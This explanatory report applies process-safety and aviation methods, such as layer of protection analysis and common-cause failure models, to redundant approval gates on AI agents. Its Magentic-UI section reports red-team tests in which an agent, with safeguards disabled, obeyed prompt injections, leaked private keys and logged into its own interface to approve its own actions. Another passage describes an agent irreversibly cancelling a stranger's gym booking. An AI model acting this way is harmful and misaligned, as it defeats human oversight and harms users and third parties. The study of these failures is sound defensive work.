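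A language model used as a gate would fail all three tests for type A. Running two copies would not solve the problem, because this rule addresses faults in individual hardware components. A systematic failure comes from the design, the software or a procedure, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a model misreads one invoice format, for example, both copies share that fault. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 requires closer examination of the design, production and testing as the SIL rises. A low miss rate in tests would not be enough to claim a SIL for the model.

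### A layer of protection analysis from start to finish

Process plants often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide which SIL a function needs. The analyst calculates how much more risk reduction a scenario needs to meet a target frequency, and this sets the required probability of failure on demand for the safety system (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*). *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) dates the method's general use to a textbook published in 2001.

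In an invented example, a solvent tank can overflow and give off vapour, which ignites and kills a worker. The company sets the tolerable frequency of one death from this cause at once in 100,000 years. The sequence can start either when the level gauge sticks or when an operator directs a delivery to a tank that is already full.

| Step | Level gauge sticks | Delivery goes to a full tank |
|---|---|---|
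| Initiating events per year | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Probability that the alarm and operator fail to stop the filling | 0.1 | 1 (no credit) |
| Probability that the vapour ignites | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that a worker is nearby | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deaths per year without an automatic trip | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The analyst gives the alarm credit when the gauge sticks, because the alarm has its own sensor, but not for the misdirected delivery, because the operator who would have to respond made the mistake and may still believe that the tank is empty. The company has no good evidence on ignition, so the analyst conservatively assumes that it is certain. A wall around the tank catches spilled liquid and protects a nearby river, but the analyst gives it no credit in this scenario because it does not stop the vapour.

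The two causes together would kill a worker 0.006 times a year, or about once in 170 years. Meeting the target requires a further 600-fold reduction. The company could achieve this by installing an automatic trip that closes the inlet valve and has a probability of failure on demand of no more than 1 in 600, which is in the SIL 2 band. The trip would face about 0.06 demands a year, so low-demand mode applies.

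The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the operator stands beside the tank during deliveries, the probability that a worker is nearby during a misdirected delivery rises from 0.1 to 1. The total becomes 0.051 deaths a year, and the trip must fail no more than about once in 5,100 demands, which is SIL 3. The analyst also has to add the causes together, because a trip that fails once in 500 demands would exactly meet the target for misdirected deliveries alone but miss it when the stuck gauge is included.

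The same method can be applied to the payments agent, which has 100 initiating events a year compared with the tank's 0.15. Even if both gates worked on every kind of error and each stopped nine in ten, one wrong payment a year would get through. To match the tank's accident frequency with independent layers that each stop nine in ten, the owner would need nearly three more layers than the tank has. Making the agent err less often, or limiting what an error can cost, may be easier than finding that many independent gates.

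### What a layer must show to earn credit

Each credit in the calculation needs evidence. GE's *LOPA workflow*, a help page for the company's plant-safety software, lists four requirements that it attributes to IEC 61511. In practice they mean roughly the following:

- **Independence:** the layer works whatever started the event and whichever other layers have failed.
- **Specificity:** its design is aimed at preventing or limiting this particular hazardous event.
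- **Dependability:** it achieves the claimed reduction in risk, taking both random and systematic failures into account.
- **Auditability:** the owner can test and maintain it, and can show that it still works.

The wall around the tank does not meet the specificity criterion. A model that reviews payments could fail the independence criterion if it reads the same malicious invoice as the agent, and the auditability criterion if its supplier can change the model without notice.

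IEC 61511 also limits the credit for an ordinary control system not built to the functional safety standards to a tenfold reduction in risk. Under that rule, a register check written as normal business software would get credit for at most a tenfold reduction, however well it did in a short test.

Analysts usually give a human response to an alarm at most the same tenfold credit. The response earns this credit only if the operator receives a clear warning from a source unaffected by the initiating fault, knows what to do, and has enough time to do it. Training and practice also count. The payments clerk would have trouble meeting these conditions if the only warning were one slightly odd invoice among hundreds. Adding a second clerk who reads the same screen would not raise the credit to a hundredfold.

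Controls credited as independent can also fail together from a common cause. The Process Improvement Institute, a safety consultancy, estimates the chance of two truly independent initiating failures happening at the same moment at around one in 10,000 a year. Its example of a shared cause is aircraft maintenance. A mechanic who serviced several engines on one day was likely to repeat any mistake on all of them, so US regulators required staggered maintenance. Similarly, an owner who changes the instructions for two model-based gates on the same afternoon risks making the same mistake in both.

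The consultancy also attributes 80% of major accident scenarios at continuous plants to start-up, shutdown and maintenance while the plant is running. Comparable periods for an agent might be a data migration or the first week after a new release, when someone has switched off a gate to get the work done.

### Aircraft and spacecraft

The US airworthiness rule for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1309, requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes extremely improbable to mean about one in a billion per flight hour or less. Less severe conditions have looser limits of about one in ten million for those classed as hazardous and one in 100,000 for those classed as major.

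The one-in-a-billion figure comes from accident history. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a limit of one in ten million for all system failures. Regulators then assumed an aircraft might have about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them. An owner with many agents, or many dangerous tools, could divide a total tolerable loss in the same way. Setting a separate target for each tool, without a total, would let the overall risk grow with every new tool.

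Since 2024, the rule has also covered hidden failures in detail. If two failures together would be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical, that a catastrophe would still be unlikely in any given hour once the hidden failure had occurred, and that the hidden failures have a combined probability of no more than one in 1,000. The last condition stops a manufacturer from using one extremely reliable part to justify a backup that may have been broken for months.

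The FAA expects manufacturers to follow a software development process that becomes more rigorous as the consequences of an error get worse, rather than to calculate a failure probability for the software. This process works for software whose engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, but a language model has no such code.

Under NASA's human-rating requirements, NPR 8705.2C, a crewed spacecraft must tolerate at least one failure without a catastrophic event. Engineers then use safety analysis to decide whether the design needs to tolerate more failures, and whether the backup should be of a different kind. NASA also sets probability limits, but for whole missions. In its Commercial Crew Program, for example, the chance of losing the crew could be no more than one in 270.

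NASA's safety policy for Space Shuttle payloads, NSTS 1700.7B, was stricter about functions operating at the wrong time. If that could cause a catastrophe, as when a rocket motor fires inside the cargo bay, the payload needed three independent inhibits. An inhibit is a physical break between an energy source and the function it powers, such as an open relay between a battery and an igniter. The motor still would not fire if any two inhibits failed or operators made two errors. Two inhibits were enough when the worst outcome was less severe.

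| Rule | Minimum number of failures | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Fault tolerance depends on the SIL | A band for each SIL |
| 14 CFR 25.1309, catastrophic conditions | More than one | About one in a billion per flight hour |
| NASA crewed spacecraft | More than one, or higher if analysis requires it | Set for the mission as a whole |
| Shuttle payloads, catastrophic functions | More than two | None for each hazard |

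NASA made exceptions for parts such as pressure vessels and load-bearing structures, where a spare is often impractical. Designers of these parts had to rely on generous margins, well-understood materials and inspection. Similarly, the double contingency principle allows a uranium plant to rely on one thick steel vessel.

The inhibit rule suits agents in one respect, because a wrong payment or deletion is a spurious operation. It also needs no failure data, which few owners of agents have. But counting controls leaves out how often each one fails. Two gates that each miss one wrong proposal in ten satisfy a requirement to tolerate one failure, yet with 100 wrong proposals a year they let one through. Where wrong proposals are this frequent, an owner needs a limit on failure frequency as well as a minimum number of controls. Three gates also give no protection against an agent that has permission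 to change their settings, just as three relays give none against a faulty computer that can close all three.

### Having less to lose

Inherently safer design reduces the hazard itself, so that less depends on the controls. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz set out the idea in a 1978 paper, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people. Its main methods are to hold less hazardous material, replace it with something less dangerous, use it in milder conditions, and simplify the plant. A vessel that holds one tonne cannot release more than that, even if its valves and alarms fail, so its size sets the bound in a bounded-consequence analysis.

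In the solvent example, a tank might be so small that a fire could injure someone but not kill. The company might then accept such a fire once in 1,000 years. The existing frequency of 0.006 a year would need only a sixfold reduction, which is less than SIL 1 provides. However, a smaller tank needs more deliveries. If deliveries, including misdirected ones, rose tenfold, the frequency would rise to 0.051 a year and the company would again need a trip, though SIL 1 would now be enough. Reducing the inventory still helps, but the extra handling offsets part of the benefit.

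An owner can apply the same methods to an agent by giving it less money, less data or less power. If the payments account holds $50,000 and the bank does not allow an overdraft, a burst of wrong payments cannot take more than that. A rule that automatically refills the account removes this limit. A customer-service agent that can read only one record at a time can disclose less than one that can export the whole list, unless it can request every record in turn.

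People can easily confuse having less hazardous material with containing it better. New Jersey, which requires chemical plants to review inherently safer technology, stretched its definition of that term to include added controls and procedures. A software cap on an AI agent's payments is also an added control rather than a reduction in the hazard, because the cap can fail.

### What the standards allow for AI

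To reduce risk, IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, repeats this order and addresses the use of AI in the second step. Its text appears unchanged in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The shared text notes that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It offers guidance rather than binding requirements.

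It sorts uses of AI into levels by how closely they affect a safety function. The table below applies these levels to the payments agent, using invented examples.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in the safety system | A model that allows or blocks payments |
| A2 | Is in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | A model that looks for faults in the register check |
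| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | A coding model that helps write the register check |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The agent itself, whose errors create demands on the gates |
| D | Has no effect on the safety function, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model that summarizes old payments from a separate copy |

The second axis is the technology. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough. Deep learning models, including language models, are more likely to fall into class II or III. If a language model is in class III, the document offers no accepted way to use it at levels A to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for any class because safety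 does not depend on the AI.

Level D is harder to reach than it may seem. An agent that can edit the supplier register can affect the gate that reads it. Even without that access, an agent that changes how often wrong proposals reach the gates fits the document's example of level C, which is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system.

That example raises a question about the design proposed in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. An AI system forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel, so that operators can act early. An independent shutdown system with conventional logic closes the valves if the gas reaches its flammable limit. The paper classifies the AI as level D. However, the AI is meant to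 make shutdowns less frequent, which looks more like level C, and it can take its readings from the same sensors as the shutdown system. Still, the shutdown does not wait for the AI's forecast or permission, and that separation is the most useful part of the design for an agent's owner.

For AI that does affect safety, the Bureau of Indian Standards text describes three arrangements, which designers can combine:

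- A simpler back-up without AI takes over, or switches the equipment off, when a monitor detects an unsafe condition.
- A supervisory function keeps the AI's actions within limits already known to be safe.
- Several AI components work redundantly, and a voting mechanism combines their outputs.

If limits are too tight, the AI can do little more than follow them. Redundant models should differ in their training data, development teams and framing of the problem, among other things. The document suggests using simulation to show that they have no common-cause failures. This is hard to show for language models, since a simulation can only cover the inputs that someone thought to include, and an attacker will look for others. The document also warns that human supervisors can add risks of their own. In its example, a driver who can't see why a self-driving car is going slowly takes over, unaware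 of ice on the road.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the work includes how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, which matters for prompt injection. Voting on the committee draft of Part 3, a set of worked examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still found no finished general standard for putting AI into safety-critical systems. Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024.

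Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), commissioned by Britain's nuclear regulator, assesses what such standards could require. It largely agrees with the 2024 paper by the British, US and Canadian regulators that the owner has to show that the whole system can cope when the AI fails. Adelard also advises against relying on a model's confidence score during operation, because little evidence links such scores to the probability of being right. A gate that sends a payment to the clerk only when the model reports low confidence would depend on that link.

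Evidence specific to agents has only begun to enter this work. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions over a whole task, whether it waits for confirmation, and whether someone can interrupt it. It offers these measures as possible evidence for a functional safety analysis and does not claim to be a safety standard. An unsafe-action rate could be used as the initiating frequency in a LOPA if the test tasks resembled the agent's real work. Showing that the gates are independent would still require separate evidence.

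## How agent systems and guidance sort actions by consequence

Developers of AI agents also match controls to an action's consequences, though they quantify far less than refineries or aircraft makers do. Most designs sort proposed actions into those the agent may never take, those it may take freely, and those that a person or another program must check first.

### Deny, allow and ask

In the usual design, which Huang and Zhou describe, a gate first applies deny rules, which override everything else. It then applies allow rules, which let routine actions through without delay, and sends the remaining actions to a person. In some systems, a second language model first decides which of these remaining actions need a human decision.

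The order matters because rules overlap. Suppose one rule allows the payments agent to update supplier records and another forbids it to change bank account numbers. Changing a supplier's account number matches both rules, so a gate that checks the deny rules first blocks it, while one that checks the allow rules first lets it through. Asking a person about actions that match no rule protects against gaps, because an action nobody foresaw waits for approval instead of going ahead.

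Allow rules exist because human review is expensive. Oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the model's processing for 20 to 25%, according to McKinsey figures quoted in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The article, an opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests keeping human judgment for cases such as a large transfer to a new recipient. Constant requests are also a safety risk, since people may start approving them without reading them.

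Some products let users choose how often the agent asks for permission. According to Huang and Zhou, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has five permission settings, from one that asks before any dangerous action to one that removes the permission checks. OpenAI's Codex CLI has a mode that runs without asking. Huang and Zhou justify this mode by pointing to its sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage. This bounded-consequence argument covers only effects that stay inside the sandbox, and an agent that can still send email can do harm outside it.

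### ActionGuard in Magentic-UI

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, give an unusually full account of such a gate. Magentic-UI is a research prototype from Microsoft that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its gate, ActionGuard, examines each action before the agent carries it out. The developer has already given every type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. A person must approve the action.
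- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A language model acting as a judge decides whether a person must approve it.
- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page. The action goes ahead at once.

The judge receives the proposed action and the history of the task. Its instructions require human approval if the action could affect safety or security, would be hard to undo, touches private data or important settings, or could significantly affect other people. If the judge is unsure, it should ask for approval. The instructions list sending an email and making a purchase as actions that need approval. They are less clear about files. They require approval for code that creates "files that were not approved" but also list creating files among the harmless actions.

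No label forbids an action outright, so a person can approve anything the rest of the system makes possible. The judge reads the task history, so text from a hostile web page can mislead both the judge and the agent.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 attacks on the system, including fake browser updates, requests for private keys and prompt injections. None worked against the default configuration, but ActionGuard was only one of several safeguards. The agent also ran in a sandbox, used a fresh browser with no saved passwords, and needed a person's approval for each new plan.

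The published results show how much these other safeguards contributed. When a user told the agent to read a private key, it asked permission, but even with approval it could not read the key because the key was not in the sandbox. When a user told it to print its environment variables, which often include passwords, it printed them, but this did no harm because the sandbox held no secrets. In eight of the prompt-injection scenarios the agent made a new plan and waited for approval, and in three it ignored the injected text.

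These tests don't measure the judge's miss rate, because nobody tested it alone. They also don't show that the whole system is highly reliable. By the formula behind Srivastava's test counts, 24 attacks with no successes rule out only success rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence. Even that holds only if the 24 are a fair sample of what an attacker would try.

The team then disabled the safeguards and ran the agent on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The fake updates and similar tricks still failed, but the team reworded the injected text and got the agent to leak private keys and search email for one-time login codes. The agent also logged into its own web interface to approve its own actions. Requiring a person's approval is not an independent control if the agent can give that approval itself. The evaluations date from April and May 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often newer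 models would resist the same attacks.

In a separate study, 12 people used Magentic-UI for an hour each. They welcomed approval requests for payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought it unnecessary to ask before adding an item to a shopping cart, while two would have accepted more requests than strictly necessary. Four wanted the option to change the plan instead of only approving or refusing. ActionGuard's labels record only reversibility, but these users also cared how much a mistake would matter.

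### How R-BED grades an action

R-BED, Srivastava's proposed framework, grades severity, spread and reversibility separately. Consequence runs from class 1 (low) to class 4 (severe), and exposure from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad). Reversibility has four grades:

- **R0:** the action has no external effect.
- **R1:** the system can reverse it automatically.
- **R2:** reversing it takes effort or compensation.
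- **R3:** nobody can reverse it.

The owner decides at which reversibility grade an action needs human approval. A separate set of rules assigns each path to harm a tier from T1 to T4, and the tier determines how closely the owner monitors that path. The owner goes through the rules in order and stops at the first one that fits.

| Rule | Condition | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class 3 or 4, and the controls lack measured effectiveness, the evidence is out of date or unresolved, or harm may start before anyone detects the failure | T1 |
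| 2 | Class 4 or irreversible, with verified controls, current evidence and fast detection | T2, never below |
| 3 | Class 3, with verified controls and current evidence | T2 |
| 4 | Class 2, with exposure of 3 or 4 and weak controls or evidence | T2 |
| 5 | Any other class 2, or class 1 with broad exposure and weak controls | T3 |
| 6 | Everything else | T4 |

By default, a T1 path gets a daily automatic check, a weekly human review and a monthly retest of its controls, and its permission to operate lasts at most 90 days. A T4 path gets a monthly automatic check and a yearly human review and retest, and its permission can last up to a year. Srivastava offers these intervals as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

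A control on a high-consequence path counts only after someone has measured its effectiveness against a threshold set in advance. Srivastava also expects an independent party to verify the measurement. Limiting how much work the agent does is not enough. Restricting a support agent to 5% of tickets puts fewer customers at risk, but the agent can still cause harm on those tickets. The owner must also name a tested control outside the model that blocks the path to harm.

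R-BED does not set a minimum number of controls. An owner may rely on a single barrier, but must stop the system if that barrier fails a retest. Under R-BED, two barriers are presumed to be possibly correlated unless the owner shows otherwise. To show this, the owner of the payments agent could run the register check on an outdated register while the clerk has a heavy workload, and count the wrong payments that pass both.

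Until then, the owner can claim only that both gates fail together no more often than the better one fails alone. If one gate misses 10% of wrong payments and the other misses 20%, both could miss as many as 10%, compared with 2% if their misses were independent.

### Reading, emailing, paying and deleting

The table below applies these grades to four actions at the invented payments company. The classes are illustrative, because a $10,000 loss that threatens one company may be minor for another.

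| Action | Consequence | Exposure | Reversibility | Tier with weak controls | Tier with verified controls and fast detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one supplier's record | 1 | 1 | R0 | T4 | T4 |
| Emailing one supplier's invoice history to an outside address | 2 | 1 | R3 | T3 | T2 |
| Paying a supplier $10,000 | 3 | 1 | R2 | T1 | T2 |
| Deleting the only backup of the accounts | 4 | 4 | R3 | T1 | T2 |

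If the owner requires approval for actions graded R2 or higher, a person must approve the email, the payment and the deletion. Reading a record doesn't need approval, but it keeps its low grade only if the agent doesn't disclose the record. In Srivastava's hypothetical example, a refund agent shows one customer another customer's account. R-BED counts this as high-consequence because the harm, though moderate, is irreversible.

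The rules are flawed because, taken literally, they give the email a lower monitoring priority when its controls are weak than when they are verified. Rule 1 does not apply because the email is only class 2, and rule 2 applies only if the controls are verified, so rule 5 applies when they are weak. The words "never below" suggest that Srivastava meant T2 to be the minimum for every irreversible action, and an owner should apply the rules that way. The tier rules, like the rest of R-BED, are untested, and Srivastava has not released software that implements them.

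The payment is R2 because the company may get the money back, but R3 is more realistic if a fraudster receives it. Deleting the backup does no harm until the live database fails and nobody can restore it. If nobody checks the backups before then, the company discovers the deletion only once it does harm, and the action stays in T1 however good its other controls are.

### When the label is wrong

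An action's name may not reveal its effect. A command that deletes a database may set a company back a few minutes in a test system but ruin it in production, the live system its business depends on. The agent may write the same command in both cases, and the credentials or server address that the harness attaches can determine which database is deleted.

A gate that sorts actions by tool name gives both deletions the same label. A permissive label exposes the live database, while a strict one makes a person approve every harmless deletion in the test system. Huang and Zhou note that any such sorting involves this trade-off, since categories that are too coarse block safe actions and categories that are too fine require a complicated classifier that is hard to maintain.

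The target of an action can matter as much as the system it runs in. The SC Media commentary *The API was built for applications* describes an agent that a man in Melbourne used to book gym classes. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it cancelled the booking of the person ahead of him and could not undo the cancellation. The booking service did not check whose reservation the agent was cancelling. A rule that allowed the agent to "cancel a booking" would have covered both his own reservation and a stranger's.

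A mislabeled action skips every gate reserved for its true class, so one wrong label can defeat several gates. Suppose two independent gates each miss one dangerous action in 100, so together they miss one in 10,000. If the classifier labels one dangerous action in 1,000 as harmless, and those actions bypass both gates, about 11 in 10,000 get through. Ten of those 11 were mislabeled, so adding a third gate behind the classifier would hardly help.

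ActionGuard's "never irreversible" label carries this risk because neither the judge nor a person sees the actions given that label. The label is reasonable for scrolling a page, but not for clicking a button, because the effect of a click depends on the page.

The gate should therefore get the facts that determine the label from a source the agent does not control, such as the credentials in use. Giving the agent separate credentials that work only in the test system is safer still, because a wrong label then cannot expose the live system.

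The gate also needs a rule for missing information. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) distinguishes a lookup that succeeds but finds nothing from one that fails, and warns against replacing either result with a convenient default. An agent that needs a fact and cannot establish it should withhold the action or refer it to a person. By that rule, a gate that cannot determine which system a deletion would affect should not default to the test system.

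Labels also go out of date. R-BED ties each piece of evidence to the model, tools, permissions and data it depends on. When one of these changes, such as when someone gives the agent live credentials, the affected evidence needs a review or a new test, or becomes invalid. The outcome depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on what changed.

### When one gate changes what another has approved

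Some gates correct an action instead of blocking it, and a correction can undermine an approval another gate has already given. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this problem with three gates that check an agent's authority, its budget and the data it relied on.

Suppose the payments agent proposes to pay an invoice for €9,500. At the exchange rate the agent used, the payment comes to $9,975, and the authority gate approves it because it is under the $10,000 limit. The data gate then finds that the rate is out of date and substitutes the current one, which raises the payment to $10,450. The company therefore makes a payment above the limit even though both gates worked as designed.

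Besanson simulated an agent that orders stock. In one decision, the authority limit was 35.54, and the order was worth 31.06 at a corrupted price but 40.02 at the correct one. When each gate checked the original order only once, the order went ahead and broke the limit. This happened in 239 of 10,164 decisions in one run. Besanson deliberately set the limits between the two values, so the figure shows that the problem is possible but doesn't estimate how often companies face it.

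The fix is to make the correction, recalculate everything that depends on it, and put the final action through every gate again, including the one that made the correction. The strictest verdict then applies. In 30 runs with this procedure, Besanson found no executed action that broke a gate's rule.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Each gate must return the same result for the same action and circumstances, which a language model used as a judge may not do. Corrections must eventually stop, and repeating one must have no further effect. Nothing relevant may change between the last check and the action. Two agents that check the same remaining budget at the same moment could violate this condition, because each might then spend it.

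Human approval needs the same protection. According to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break*, finance chiefs are tying approvals to the exact amount, recipient and account, so that an agent cannot change a payment after a person has approved it. If a gate corrects the amount, the person has to approve the payment again.

When two gates can both make corrections, their order matters. Suppose an agent with a $1,000 budget orders 100 items at a mistaken price of $5 each, when the true price is $20. If the data gate goes first, it corrects the total to $2,000, and the budget gate then halves the order to 50 items for $1,000. If the budget gate goes first, it passes the $500 order unchanged, and the data gate then corrects the total to $2,000. A final recheck would stop that order but would not reduce it to fit the budget.

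In Besanson's tests, changing the order of the two corrections changed the result for 86 of 243 combinations of price, quantity and budget. Besanson recommends fixing the order in the written policy and recording any change to it. This solves the problem for the two corrections in the simulation. With three or more, one correction may make an earlier one necessary again, and the paper does not solve that case.

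The way a system combines verdicts can also prevent a single gate from stopping a harmful action. Suppose three gates each score 1 for a pass and 0 for a refusal, and an action goes ahead if the average is at least 0.6. Two passes and one refusal average 0.67, so the action proceeds despite the refusal. The gates are redundant controls only if each one can veto the action.

Even with vetoes and rechecks, the combined gates could not detect a kind of error that none of them covered. Besanson's data gate accepted wrong prices that looked plausible, stored them as trusted values, and used them to "correct" later orders. This happened about 15 times per run in the daily ordering simulation. Waiting for three consistent readings before trusting a value cut the average to 0.2. A payments company faces the same danger if its approved-supplier register accepts new bank details after only one payment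 has passed the gates.

### What official guidance asks for

Of the official texts considered here, Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring redundant controls. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

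Because both people must confirm the match, either can stop the action. They verify it separately but are not fully independent, since both may be looking at the same poor photograph. The rest of Article 14 requires human oversight but does not require a second independent control or a limit on harm.

These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, which entered into force that month, had postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include biometric identification, hiring and credit scoring, the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside this list.

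In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for AI agents, which covers all organizations that deploy them in the country. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts as assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. The first part is close to a requirement to limit harm, but the four do not include a requirement for several independent controls.

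The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, followed in July with Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which it developed with banks and technology companies. SAFR covers agents that make payments, submit trading orders or approve credit, according to Fintech News Singapore. It addresses what an agent is authorized to do, how the institution checks each proposed action before execution, and what records the institution keeps. Some actions trigger human review.

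Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that actions need to be checked as they happen because agents work too fast for people to intervene in practice. Under SAFR, agents are therefore kept within mandates and risk boundaries that the institution sets beforehand. SAFR combines these limits with human review, but institutions do not have to adopt either. Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

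In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary and more general. Srivastava describes it as a set of outcomes for organizations to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. It leaves organizations to choose the controls for a payment or a deletion. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their guidance on the risks of financial models, but Srivastava reports that a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

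Accounting practice has a stricter rule than most of this guidance. Under segregation of duties, no one person may request, approve and carry out the same payment. According to PYMNTS, the same rule is emerging for finance agents, because an agent that can create a supplier, approve its invoice and release the money would hold powers that companies have kept separate for decades.

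## What probability theory says about redundant checks on agents

Segregating duties, or adding any second check, reduces harm only if the two checks miss different payments. Suppose the payments agent makes 100 wrong proposals a year and two checkers examine each one. Either checker can block a payment, and each misses 1% of the wrong ones. One checker alone would let through an average of one wrong payment a year. If the two miss independently, the chance that both miss a given wrong proposal is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, so on average one wrong payment passes both every 100 years.

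That hundredfold improvement holds only if the two checkers miss proposals independently. If they always miss the same proposals, one wrong payment a year gets through, and if they never miss the same one, none does. An owner who has only tested each checker separately can't tell where in that range the pair falls.

### Misses with a shared cause

Engineers often allow for common-cause failure with the beta-factor model, which IEC 61508 suggests. The model assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each checker's misses comes from a cause that defeats both at once, such as a bad entry in a supplier register that both of them read. The remaining misses are independent. If each checker misses a fraction p of wrong proposals, the probability that both miss the same one is

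P = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this comes to 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.0011. About 0.11 wrong payments a year now pass both checkers, or about one every nine years. Shared causes produce only a tenth of each checker's misses but more than 90% of the wrong payments that get through.

A shared cause matters more when the checkers are good. The two terms in the formula are about equal when β equals p, so a β of 0.01 roughly doubles the rate at which two checkers that each miss 1% of wrong payments fail together. Halving each checker's miss rate cuts the number of wrong payments that get through to a quarter if the pair is independent, but only to about half if β = 0.1.

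A third checker of the same kind would help even less, cutting the yearly figure from 0.108 to 0.100. This is because the common cause is assumed to defeat every component in the group, as stated in PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for reliability software. Nuclear plant analysts mostly use more detailed models, which estimate from failure records how often two, three or more components fail together. Few owners of agents have such records, so the value of 0.1 here is only an illustration.

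Some assessors avoid choosing a value for β. They assume a higher miss rate for each checker than the tests suggest, multiply the two rates, and hope that the pessimism makes up for any dependence between the checkers. Littlewood and Povyakalo try to formalize this practice in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*. In the payments example, doubling both miss rates to 2% gives 0.04 wrong payments a year, well below the 0.11 that β = 0.1 implies. The owner would have to assume a miss rate of about 3.3% for each checker to reach 0.11.

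### Payments that are hard for every checker

Checkers can also fail together without any shared component or event, because some wrong payments are harder to catch than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification.

Their model starts from all the programs that such teams might write. For an input x, θ(x) is the fraction of those programs that get x wrong, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. If two teams work separately, their programs fail independently on any given input, so both get x wrong with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that arise in use, which the symbol E denotes, gives

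P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two average failure rates, which is how often both programs would fail together if their failures were independent. Var(θ), the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than independence predicts whenever difficulty varies.

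Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the effect with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%. If the two sets of conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

The excess can be much larger when failures are rare. In the table below, each checker misses 1% of wrong proposals on average, but all the misses are in a group of hard-to-catch ones, such as good forgeries of a real supplier's invoices.

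| Share of wrong proposals that are hard | Chance that a checker misses a hard one | Wrong payments a year that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 100% | 1 |

If one checker misses a wrong proposal, that proposal is more likely to be hard, so the other checker is more likely to miss it too. When 10% of wrong proposals are hard, the second checker misses 10% of the wrong proposals that get past the first, although it misses only 1% of all wrong proposals.

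The yearly figure in that case is 0.1, almost the same as with β = 0.1. Adding a third checker would cut this figure tenfold here, but made almost no difference in the beta-factor model. Counting how often two checkers fail together therefore does not show how much a third would help.

Eckhardt and Lee mainly studied programs that decide by majority vote, and their results are a reason for caution about panels of models that vote on an action. When 60% of possible programs fail on an input, adding voters makes the result worse, because a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. If any one of three checkers can refuse a payment, all three miss such an input only 22% of the time, though they will also refuse more genuine payments.

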